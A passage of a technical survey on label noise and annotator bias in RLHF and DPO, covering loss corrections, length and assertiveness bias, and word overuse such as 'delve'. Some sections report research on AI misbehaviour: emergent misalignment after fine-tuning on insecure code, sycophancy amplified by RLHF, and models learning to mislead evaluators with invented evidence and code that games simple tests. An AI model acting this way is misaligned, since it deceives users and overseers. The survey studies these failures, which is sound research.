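Suppose A is truly better and the model scores it 1 point higher than B, so that $L_A$ is 0.31 and $L_B$ is 1.31. With $e$ at 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.02 for a correct label and 1.65 for a flipped one. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these average 0.31, the same loss a clean label would give.

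The correction works only on average, because rDPO can't identify the flipped pairs. It adds $e/(1-2e)$ to the weight of every update, so a wrong label pushes the model harder in the wrong direction than under DPO. Correct labels get the same increase and outnumber wrong ones, but training becomes noisier and so needs more data.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the labels and scored the results from 0 to 1. With 40% of the labels flipped at random, DPO scored 0.88, while rDPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. A more cautious correction called cDPO, which makes the model less confident in every label, scored 0.83. These were ideal conditions for rDPO, since the researchers had removed close pairs and chosen the flip rate themselves.

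Wang and colleagues use a different loss, UDPO. Apart from a constant, it is the negative logarithm of $e + (1-2e)\,\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the score of the answer marked as better minus the score of the other. This is the flip formula with the model's prediction in place of $p$. If the model scores the answer marked as better far below the other, the label is probably a flip, so it gets little weight. When $\Delta$ is −4 and $e$ is 0.2, the weight of the update is 0.98 under DPO, 1.32 under rDPO and 0.05 under UDPO.

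On HH with 40% of labels flipped, this raised Llama's win rate from 69.8% with DPO to 85.6%, about what DPO achieved with no added flips. rDPO reached 84.4%. The researchers searched for the best settings at each noise level, which would be harder for a developer without clean labels to test on.

UDPO also beat DPO on the original HH labels, by 90.8% to 85.4%. Much of the improvement on unflipped data may come from restraining DPO, so it doesn't show that the original labels are full of errors. On the original TL;DR labels, a method called IPO had a win rate of 86.5%, compared with DPO's 72.2%. IPO makes no assumption about wrong labels and only stops the model from widening score gaps without limit.

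Giving little weight to surprising labels also means giving little weight to an expert who corrects a mistake the model makes confidently, because the expert's label looks just like a flip. The theory behind UDPO also assumes that every pair has one answer that is certainly better. Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm under that assumption, and they recommend a setting that corresponds to 44% flips. But if people really split 60 to 40 on a pair, that setting drives the model towards complete certainty about which answer is better.

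### Errors on hard examples

All these corrections are simplest when every label is equally likely to be wrong. In practice, annotators make more mistakes on long, technical or closely matched answers. Suppose half the pairs are easy and have no errors, while the other half are hard and have 40% errors. The average is 20%, so a developer applies rDPO with $e$ at 0.2. If A is the better answer and $e_x$ is the true error rate for the pair, the expected loss is

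$$\frac{(1-e-e_x)\,L_A + (e_x-e)\,L_B}{1-2e}.$$

The correction is right on average but wrong for every pair in the dataset. For the hard pairs, the expected corrected loss is $0.67L_A + 0.33L_B$, the same as ordinary training with 33% flips, so the correction lowers the effective flip rate only from 40% to 33%. For the easy pairs, it is $1.33L_A - 0.33L_B$, which rewards the model for widening the gap indefinitely.

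Experiments suggest that a correction that assumes uniform flips works less well when flips are not uniform, but can still help. Wang and colleagues concentrated flips on HH pairs to which a reward model had given similar scores. With an average of 40% of labels flipped, Qwen3 1.7B won 56.4% of comparisons when trained with DPO, 63.7% with rDPO and 68.0% with UDPO. rDPO's advantage over DPO was 7 points, compared with 10 when the flips were uniform. Xu and colleagues made flips depend on length and other features. rDPO then did worse than DPO at every flip rate on UltraFeedback but much better on HH_Golden. With 10% of HH_Golden labels flipped, rDPO won 82.8% of comparisons, compared with 34.1% for DPO.

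Xu and colleagues propose estimating, during training, the probability that each pair's label is flipped. Their method's win rate was 67% to 70% on UltraFeedback and 79% to 89% on HH_Golden across all four flip rates. However, the researchers generated the flips with a logistic formula, and the method also uses a logistic formula to estimate them. They made the task harder by giving the method only the length features, but real mistakes may not follow any such formula. With no added flips, the method performed about as well as DPO on UltraFeedback and less than two points better on HH_Golden.

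No loss function can recover the right order from labels alone if most of them are wrong. When most annotators make the same systematic mistake, $e_x$ is above one half for the affected pairs, and collecting more labels only gives the model more evidence for the wrong order.

Even when fewer than half of the labels are flipped, we can't tell from them why people disagree. If annotators favor A 56% of the time, the true preference for A may be 56% with no mistakes, or 80% with 40% of labels flipped. One response is to collect several judgments per pair and give less weight to pairs on which annotators are closely split. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* multiplies a pair's score gap by 0.9 if the split is 95 to 5, and by 0.1 if it is 55 to 45. On Plasma Plan with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, this method beat DPO by 1.3 to 1.5 points. It reduces the influence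 of closely split pairs without determining whether the split comes from error or from taste.

### Does relabeling prove the human labels wrong?

A developer can also try to repair the labels instead of changing the loss. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a system in which a language model labels the data, a reward model finds the pairs that the language model probably got wrong, and people check those pairs. The researchers reversed 25% of the labels in one public dataset and 20% in another, and models trained on the revised data did better.

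Those percentages may differ from the human annotators' error rates, because the relabeling model also makes mistakes. How much an AI judge's agreement with the new labels strengthens the evidence against the human labels depends on whether the judge's mistakes are independent of the relabeling model's. Suppose annotators are right on 75% of pairs and the relabeling model on 80%, with independent errors. When they disagree, the human label is wrong 57% of the time. If a judge that is also right 80% of the time agrees with the model, and its errors are independent too, the figure rises to 84%. If the judge always agrees with the model, the figure stays at 57%, and reversing every disputed label would introduce 43 errors for every 57 it corrected.

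Language models often share biases, so a higher win rate from an AI judge can mean that the new labels are more accurate, or only that they are closer to the judge's preferences. Skywork's experiments suggest that this difference matters, because reversing suspect labels improved its reward model much more when human-checked examples guided the AI judges.

The more direct test is to show specialists a random sample of the reversed pairs, mixed with pairs whose labels stayed the same, without revealing which is which. If they agree with the new labels much more often than the old ones, the original labels were probably wrong. If they split evenly, the relabeling has replaced one defensible opinion with another.

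### Annotators without a settled preference

A 2026 paper argues that many annotations don't reflect a settled preference. This section has so far assumed that the annotator had a preference and that a wrong label failed to record it. But someone who has never thought about a question will usually still pick an option when asked. Survey researchers have studied this problem since the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many Americans gave different answers to the same policy question in successive interviews, as if at random.

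In the flip formula, a person who answers at random has a flip rate of 50%. If 40% of annotators do so and the rest make no mistakes, the dataset looks the same as one with 20% random flips. But the remedies differ, because training can get careless annotators to pay more attention, which won't help annotators who have no view to record.

In the 2026 paper, removing annotators who answered inconsistently changed the majority label for harm on 18.6% of prompts. That is a large effect for a step that many projects treat as routine cleaning, but it does not show that the new labels are better. When only a few people judge each prompt, removing some of them at random would also change some majorities, so random removal is the right comparison. Inconsistency may also be more common among people who are unfamiliar with a topic or who see good arguments on both sides, and removing them changes whose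 views the dataset represents.

### Wrong demonstrations

In preference data, the majority label determines which answer gets the higher score. Wrong demonstrations in supervised fine-tuning have a different effect, because the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the mix of right and wrong answers in its training data. If 10% of the answers to a certain kind of question are wrong, a model that fits the data perfectly will answer such questions wrongly about 10% of the time. Flawed chains of thought are a separate case, since the final answer may still be right.

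Wrong answers on one subject can also change a model's behavior on others. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't warn the user. They asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

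The faulty code was not enough to cause this. In a control experiment, the training examples showed an assistant providing insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class, and the resulting model did not become broadly harmful. The effect seems to depend on the kind of assistant the examples imply, since hiding a security hole from a user suggests malice or indifference, while supplying one for a class does not.

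OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers evidence for this explanation. The researchers found the same effect after training on incorrect advice about subjects such as health and law. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to compare the models before and after training. One feature that became more active was also strongly active on text about morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misbehaving model behave better. Making a model more like a character who gives bad advice may take only one change, rather than the many needed to learn thousands of separate false claims.

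The researchers also mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions. Broad misbehavior first appeared when 25% to 75% of the answers were incorrect, depending on the subject. The feature was already more active at 5%, when tests of behavior detected no broad misbehavior.

Those are shares of a narrow dataset in which all the wrong answers were deliberate. Honest mistakes scattered through a large general mixture are rarer and have less in common, so they are unlikely to have the same effect. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model on a single specialist subject and one supplier provides a large batch of bad answers. In OpenAI's experiments, a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behavior.

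## What do annotators reward by mistake, and what does the model learn from it?

Random errors in fewer than half of the labels tend to cancel out as a developer collects more labels, but mistakes that all annotators share do not. Suppose a short answer deserves a Bradley-Terry score 0.5 above a long one, but every annotator unconsciously adds 0.8 to the long answer's score for its length. Each annotator then chooses the short answer with probability σ(0.5 − 0.8), or 43%. Annotators without this bias who flip 20% of their labels at random choose it 57% of the time. The table gives the probability that a majority of annotators picks the better answer.

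| Labels collected | 20% random flips | Shared length bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 43% |
| 11 | 69% | 31% |
| 101 | 93% | 7% |

Two annotators agree 51% of the time in either case, so a developer couldn't use agreement rates to detect the bias toward long answers. A reward model that fits the biased labels will also score long answers too highly on prompts no annotator has seen, and RLHF can then raise the score just by making answers longer.

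### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent improvement came from longer answers. The researchers used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, now several generations old, and three preference datasets. Annotators labeled WebGPT, a set of long answers to questions. The preferences in the Stack Exchange set came from users' votes. For RLCD, a set of dialogues, a model was instructed to write one good answer and one bad one.

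| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the SFT model after RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate when the reward was length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

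To separate length from other qualities, the researchers grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared scores within each band. The 2% for WebGPT is a rough estimate, because few answers from before and after training fell into the same band. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. AI judges liked the resulting answers about as much as those from ordinary RLHF. Any length bias in the judges doesn't fully explain this result. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the WebGPT SFT model, those answers were longer than the length-trained model's, but their win rate was only 48%. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and led the model to write more descriptive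 answers.

WebGPT's annotators favored longer answers only slightly, but the reward model's scores depended mostly on length. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72. The reward model correctly predicted only 61.5% of held-out WebGPT choices and learned little from most training pairs. Its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer. Length is easier to learn than accuracy, so a reward model can turn annotators' slight preference for longer answers into a strong one.

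### Assertiveness

Annotators may also trust an answer because it sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. Crowd workers from Prolific marked the answers for particular kinds of error, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table leaves out answers that refused the request.

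| Style of answer | Crowd workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowd workers found the fewest. The researchers' error rates are imprecise because they come from only about 60 answers in each of the five styles, and the researchers acknowledge that their own ratings aren't strictly unbiased. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be due to chance in sampling. The cautious answers were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain their lower error rate.

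The crowd workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and typically made over £13 an hour, which implies they spent less than three minutes on a pair. Few people could check every claim in two answers in that time.

The evidence that RLHF then makes models more assertive is weaker. Overall quality ratings correlated with assertiveness (0.68), and Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had gone through RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality rating. But the two models differ in many other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

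### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, typically by agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for its origin in Anthropic's HH dialogues. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the annotators' choices on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model did.

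No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also helped an answer win. The annotators therefore rewarded flattery somewhat, but they did not generally prefer it to the truth.

The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2, which learned partly from the same data. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. The agreeing answer usually lost to a correction with an explanation, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The test was demanding because each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers without internet access also usually chose the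 explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to refute.

As reinforcement learning on Claude 2 progressed, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users said they liked. It was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage, so annotators' comparisons can't be the only source of its sycophancy. But when the researchers used the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased.

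*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reexamined HH and two other datasets with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Sharma and colleagues' feature for matching the user's beliefs did not separate correct beliefs from incorrect ones, so part of the effect they found may reflect annotators preferring answers that agreed with users who were right. OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 is better known, but it is mainly evidence about feedback from users rather than annotators.

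### How optimization amplifies a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when RLHF makes such a bias worse. In the ideal solution of the RLHF problem, the trained model's probability of each answer is proportional to the starting model's probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose a user states a false belief, the starting model agrees with probability $p$, and every agreeing answer scores $g$ higher than every correction. The trained model's probability of agreeing, $p'$, then follows from

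$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{g/\beta}.$$

Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 57% of the time, so $g$ is 0.3, and let $\beta$ be 0.1. The odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 20, so a model that agreed 20% of the time before RLHF agrees 83% of the time afterwards. If annotators instead choose the correction 57% of the time, the rate falls from 20% to about 1%. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before RLHF. If it agreed 0.1% of the time, a 57% preference for agreement raises the rate to only 2%.

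When answers vary in quality, their average score can be misleading about whether training will make a behavior more common. For example, nine in ten answers that agree with the user might score 0.2 above a correction, while the tenth is so fawning that it scores 2.9 below. Agreeing answers then score lower than the correction on average, and very light training makes agreement less common. Stronger training nearly eliminates the fawning answer and favors the other nine, so agreement becomes more common.

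Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement. They added false beliefs to factual questions and had a model write 64 answers to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to an SFT model, drawing N answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. Increasing N made agreement more common on prompts where the reward favored it and less common on the others. The reward favored correction on most prompts, so selection usually made the answers more truthful in this test. However, a version of the model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the SFT model.

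Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but didn't test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote a prompt judges the answers, since that person may share the misconception. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) extends the argument to biases from changes in an annotator's state and proposes a way to audit data for them.

### Wrong answers that look right

Sycophancy appeals to the person asking the question, but RLHF can also make a model better at misleading the people who check its answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes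 to decide whether it worked. The 35 evaluators for the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, and the 10 for the programming task were students with Python experience. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters using three sources of reward. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

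| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in answers approved | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | People's judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Users' votes on Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two easiest tests for each problem | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. On the reading task, they learned to argue for wrong answers more consistently and to invent more convincing evidence, including statistics. On the programming task, they wrote tangled code that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds compared with 540), so they weren't being lazy.

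The programming reward came from automated tests instead of people. In a pilot study, evaluators had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest ones. This reward's correlation with evaluators' judgments was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators, so it imitated quick human checking reasonably well. The reading results are more direct evidence about human judgments, though evaluators were already doing little better than guessing before RLHF. A developer relying on the same kind of evaluation would have concluded that all three models had improved.

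### Finding the hidden criteria in a dataset

All these studies began with a suspected bias, so they could miss one that nobody had thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that doesn't need a list of suspects. It has four steps:

1. Convert the two answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one list from the other.
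2. Train a sparse autoencoder to describe each difference with about 4 of 32 possible features.
3. Ask a language model to describe each feature in words, and check the description against other pairs.
4. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length stays the same.

The researchers applied it to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On average, these few features achieved about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. The table lists some of their findings.

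| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 points |
| HH | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions rather than staying neutral | −8 points |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps rather than advice about mindset | +17 points |
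| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |

HH's annotators marked down uncertainty, as Hosking and colleagues' results would suggest, but PRISM's participants disliked definite opinions, so the preference for confidence is not universal. The datasets also conflict on safety. HH's annotators favored deflecting harmful requests, while Arena's users strongly penalized refusals, so a developer who mixes the two datasets may train a model on contradictory judgments. Few researchers would have thought to test for the large penalty on sustainability.

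These are correlations, so a feature may only occur alongside what people actually liked. In one check, 60.4% of the reasons that Community Alignment's annotators wrote matched a feature the method found in the pair of answers, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random from the rest. The method is also unlikely to detect a preference for convincing errors, because its numerical representation of an answer contains little information about whether the answer is correct.

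Another way to look for the criteria is to compress a preference dataset into a short list of written principles, as Findeis and colleagues (2025) do in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. The list can expose annotators' biases. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead extracts features from the reward model itself. This could reveal problems like the reliance on length in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, where the reward model exaggerated the length bias in the data.

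### Which remedies change the trained model?

The evidence is clearest for length controls. Singhal and colleagues retrained their models with several of these controls. The table shows the average answer length in tokens, with the win rate against the standard RLHF model in brackets.

| Change to training | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Triple the KL penalty | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
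| Balance the preference data by length | | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
| Add answers to other prompts as rejected examples | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |

The researchers balanced each dataset by removing pairs until, at each difference in length, longer answers won as often as shorter ones. This worked very well on Stack Exchange, where the answers became shorter and better. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the researchers report no assistant trained with it. Removing the length signal leaves almost nothing to optimize if a reward model has learned little else.

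Another proposal is to have annotators rate accuracy separately from overall quality. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers rated errors separately, and assertiveness still misled them. The workers also reported more factual errors in answers that the researchers had paired with the wrong prompt, although a mismatched prompt doesn't make a fact false. This suggests that a poor overall impression affected the separate ratings. Wu and colleagues (2023) used separate ratings of particular passages for RLHF and reported better results than with overall preferences, but that doesn't show that such ratings are free of these biases. Lambert lists as an open question how ratings on several qualities compare with simple preferences on the same data.

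Giving annotators more time may not be enough. In Wen and colleagues' first reading experiment, the reward model learned from people who judged arguments without a time limit. After RLHF, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted still rose by 24.1 points, compared with 23.5 when the reward model learned from quick votes on Chatbot Arena. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled test of time. Better tools helped Skywork's annotators produce a better reward model, but that experiment didn't measure the effect on an assistant. Wen and colleagues point out that most tools for helping evaluators have no published test on errors that mislead people.

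Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops RLHF from increasing sycophancy. In the simple example above, the penalty equals $g$, the 0.3 points by which the reward favors agreement. They did not train a model with this penalty. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had found that a similar penalty reduces sycophancy under best-of-N selection, which chooses among a model's answers without changing the model. Any such penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when an answer only implies it.

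Developers can also correct the labels. Movva and colleagues relabeled the Arena examples in which users had voted against refusing harmful requests. This improved the reward model's safety score on RewardBench 2 by 37% without lowering its overall performance. That score measures the reward model rather than the behavior of an assistant.

Wen and colleagues retrained their models with a reward based on known correct answers instead of one that imitated human judgment. The models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, but the fix only works for tasks where a developer can check the answers automatically.

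## Do chatbots pick up their word habits from annotators?

Annotators' preferences may also affect a chatbot's vocabulary. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, readers noticed that it overused certain words, above all "delve". A popular explanation is that "delve" came from annotators in African countries, where the word is more common in formal English. Researchers have documented the overuse well and have some evidence that post-training causes it, but nobody has shown that the annotators' dialect is responsible.

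### The rise of "delve"

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed a method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID pandemic. They counted how many of 15.1 million English biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 contained each word in each year. They extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how often each word would have appeared in 2024 without chatbots. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted, and "underscores" in almost 14 times as many. The more common word "potential" appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts.

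Kobak and colleagues found 379 style words whose use had risen unexpectedly in 2024, two-thirds of them verbs. During the pandemic, the words that rose unexpectedly were almost all related to subject matter, such as "respiratory". A new disease can't explain a sudden rise in style words like "delves" in biomedical abstracts. By combining many of these style words, the researchers estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

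A follow-up from the same group, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, gives a tighter estimate. Let $p$ be the share of papers that would contain a given word without chatbots, $q$ the share that do contain it, $u$ the share written with a chatbot's help, and $\ell$ the share of those that contain the word. Then

$$q = (1-u)\,p + u\,\ell, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = \frac{q-p}{\ell-p} \ge \frac{q-p}{1-p},$$

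because $\ell$ can't exceed 1. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with a predicted 33%, so authors used a chatbot on at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of them. With larger sets of words and the full text of papers, the estimate for that month was 89%. It depends on a trend from 2018 to 2022 still being accurate three years later, and by then some people may have picked up chatbots' favorite words while others avoided them.

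Published papers are only indirect evidence of what a chatbot writes. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) had ChatGPT-3.5 write almost 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones. They identified 21 words that ChatGPT used more than human authors did and that had also become much more common in published abstracts for no obvious reason. The table shows how often four of them occurred per million words.

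| Word | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | Biomedical abstracts | arXiv abstracts | Mostly news | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 183 | 23 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| intricate | 163 | 316 | 6.2 | 17.9 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| underscores | 60 | 1,049 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| groundbreaking | 39 | 18 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 2.3 |

ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" at least 50 times as often as any of these collections of human writing. Almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so chatbots may have amplified an existing trend.

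### The case for annotators' dialect

In April 2024 the Guardian journalist Alex Hern suggested that words like "delve" are more common in the varieties of English used by the people who give feedback on models, such as Nigerian English. The same month, the American investor Paul Graham wrote that "delve" had made him suspect ChatGPT was involved in a pitch he received, and many Nigerians objected.

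BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, quotes the founder Oluyomi Ojo as saying that Nigerians use particular vocabulary in emails while "Americans write as they speak". The novelist Elnathan John complained that people who had to learn a colonial language and speak it "better than its owners" were now hearing that nobody used basic words like "delve". One user quoted by Pulse Nigeria said the word was common, especially in speeches to formal gatherings. These replies are good evidence that "delve" sounds ordinary to many Nigerians, but they don't measure how often Nigerians use it or explain how it got into ChatGPT.

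Some African writers explain the resemblance without mentioning annotators. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, the Kenyan writer marcusolang describes learning English for a national primary-school exam. Teachers gave pupils lists of "wow words", told them to open with a proverb, and rewarded balanced sentences and neat conclusions. He traces this style to the formal English of the British Empire. He thinks language models sound similar because they learned from the same kind of text, including two centuries of formal books, papers and legal documents. In Flaming Hydra's *Delving Into Reader's Digest*, a writer of Nigerian English similarly conjectures that print culture influenced ornate vocabulary.

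Suspicion of AI use can cost writers money. According to Pan African Review's *AI learned from human writers. Now human writers are on trial*, a manuscript had attracted an offer of over $2 million, but literary agents withdrew it because they could no longer verify how the author had developed it. The author denies using AI and says that racial bias shaped the response.

African workers do some of the work behind AI systems. *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce* (Wangari and Vaidyanathan) describes a map showing that outsourcing firms employ people in 39 African countries for AI training and other digital work. Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) reports hundreds, sometimes thousands, of South African job advertisements for "AI tutors" and similar roles. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers to make ChatGPT less toxic. Those workers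 labeled harmful text for a filter, which is a different task from choosing the better of two answers.

For the dialect hypothesis to hold, people who use "delve" unusually often must have written or judged a large share of ChatGPT's training answers, and they must have preferred answers containing the word. OpenAI has not published the records that would show either. In the small survey of InstructGPT's annotators, the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi. Techsoma, an African technology outlet, describes restrictions on African workers' access to AI-training platforms and discusses Nigeria as an example, so it isn't safe to assume that a large share of the annotators were Nigerian.

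Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries, and found no variety of English in which they were especially common. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because most of the samples contain only about a million words. If "delve" normally occurs twice in a million words, a sample from a variety that uses it twice as often would contain it about four times. But a sample from a variety with the normal rate would contain it four or more times about 14% of the time by chance.

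### Comparing models before and after post-training

If annotators' feedback causes the overuse, the words should become more common after post-training. Juzek and Ward (2024) gave base and tuned versions of Llama the human abstracts and ChatGPT's versions of them, then measured each model's average entropy per word, which they interpret as how unexpected the text is to the model.

| Model | Human text, base | ChatGPT text, base | Human text, tuned | ChatGPT text, tuned |
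|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.616 | 1.633 | 1.051 | 0.886 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.862 | 1.928 | 1.174 | 1.165 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.854 | 1.838 | 1.731 | 1.653 |

Post-training reduced surprise more for ChatGPT's text than for human text in all three cases. But the two kinds of abstract also differ in sentence structure and much else, so the 21 words may have contributed little to the result.

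In their second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020, then counted the words each version used. The tuned version used "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the base version. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51 per million, although the lower figure represents only one or two uses in the base version's entire output. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of them were also more common in its output than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

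This is good evidence that Llama acquired much of its overuse of these words in post-training. It doesn't show which part of post-training caused it, because the tuned version had gone through both SFT and DPO. Juzek and Ward note that researchers don't know of any contribution from instruction tuning, but demonstrations full of these words could have the same effect as annotators who prefer them.

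### Do annotators prefer these words?

Juzek and Ward ran two experiments to test this. For the 2024 paper, they recruited 201 people in India and showed them pairs of abstracts on the same research. ChatGPT had written both abstracts, one with at least three of the 21 words and the other with none. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.174$).

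The result depended on "delve". In half of the 30 pairs, the word appeared in the first sentence of one abstract, and participants chose the other abstract about 58% of the time. They had no clear preference in the remaining pairs. The researchers suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI. If so, a 2024 test can't show how annotators felt about the word before ChatGPT made it notorious. ChatGPT also had to include the words whether or not they suited the research, which probably made some of those abstracts worse.

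The 2025 experiment avoided both problems. The researchers had the tuned Llama write 500 abstracts from each of 50 lists of keywords and discarded any that contained "delve" or another of the 21 words. They scored each remaining abstract based on how much more often the tuned model used the abstract's words than the base model did. For 30 of the lists, they paired a high-scoring abstract with a low-scoring one of similar length. The 400 participants came from countries in the Global South where English is an official or widely used language, and 90% were in Africa.

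Participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. After excluding people who failed attention checks or answered too quickly, the researchers had 4,039 ratings, and a chi-square test gave $p < 0.01$. That test treats the ratings as independent, though they came from 213 people judging the same 30 pairs. The researchers also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, but the published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 55%. The significant result reported for that model comes from comparing the estimate with zero instead of the 50% expected from guessing. The preference may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the chi-square test suggests.

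RLHF can amplify even a small preference, as it can with sycophancy. By the same formula, with the KL penalty's weight $\beta$ at 0.1, a 52.4% preference would multiply the odds of the favored kind of answer by about 2.6. But "underscore" became 29 times as common in the tuned Llama. This preference alone would produce that increase only if $\beta$ were about 0.03, so either training was less restrained or something else contributed.

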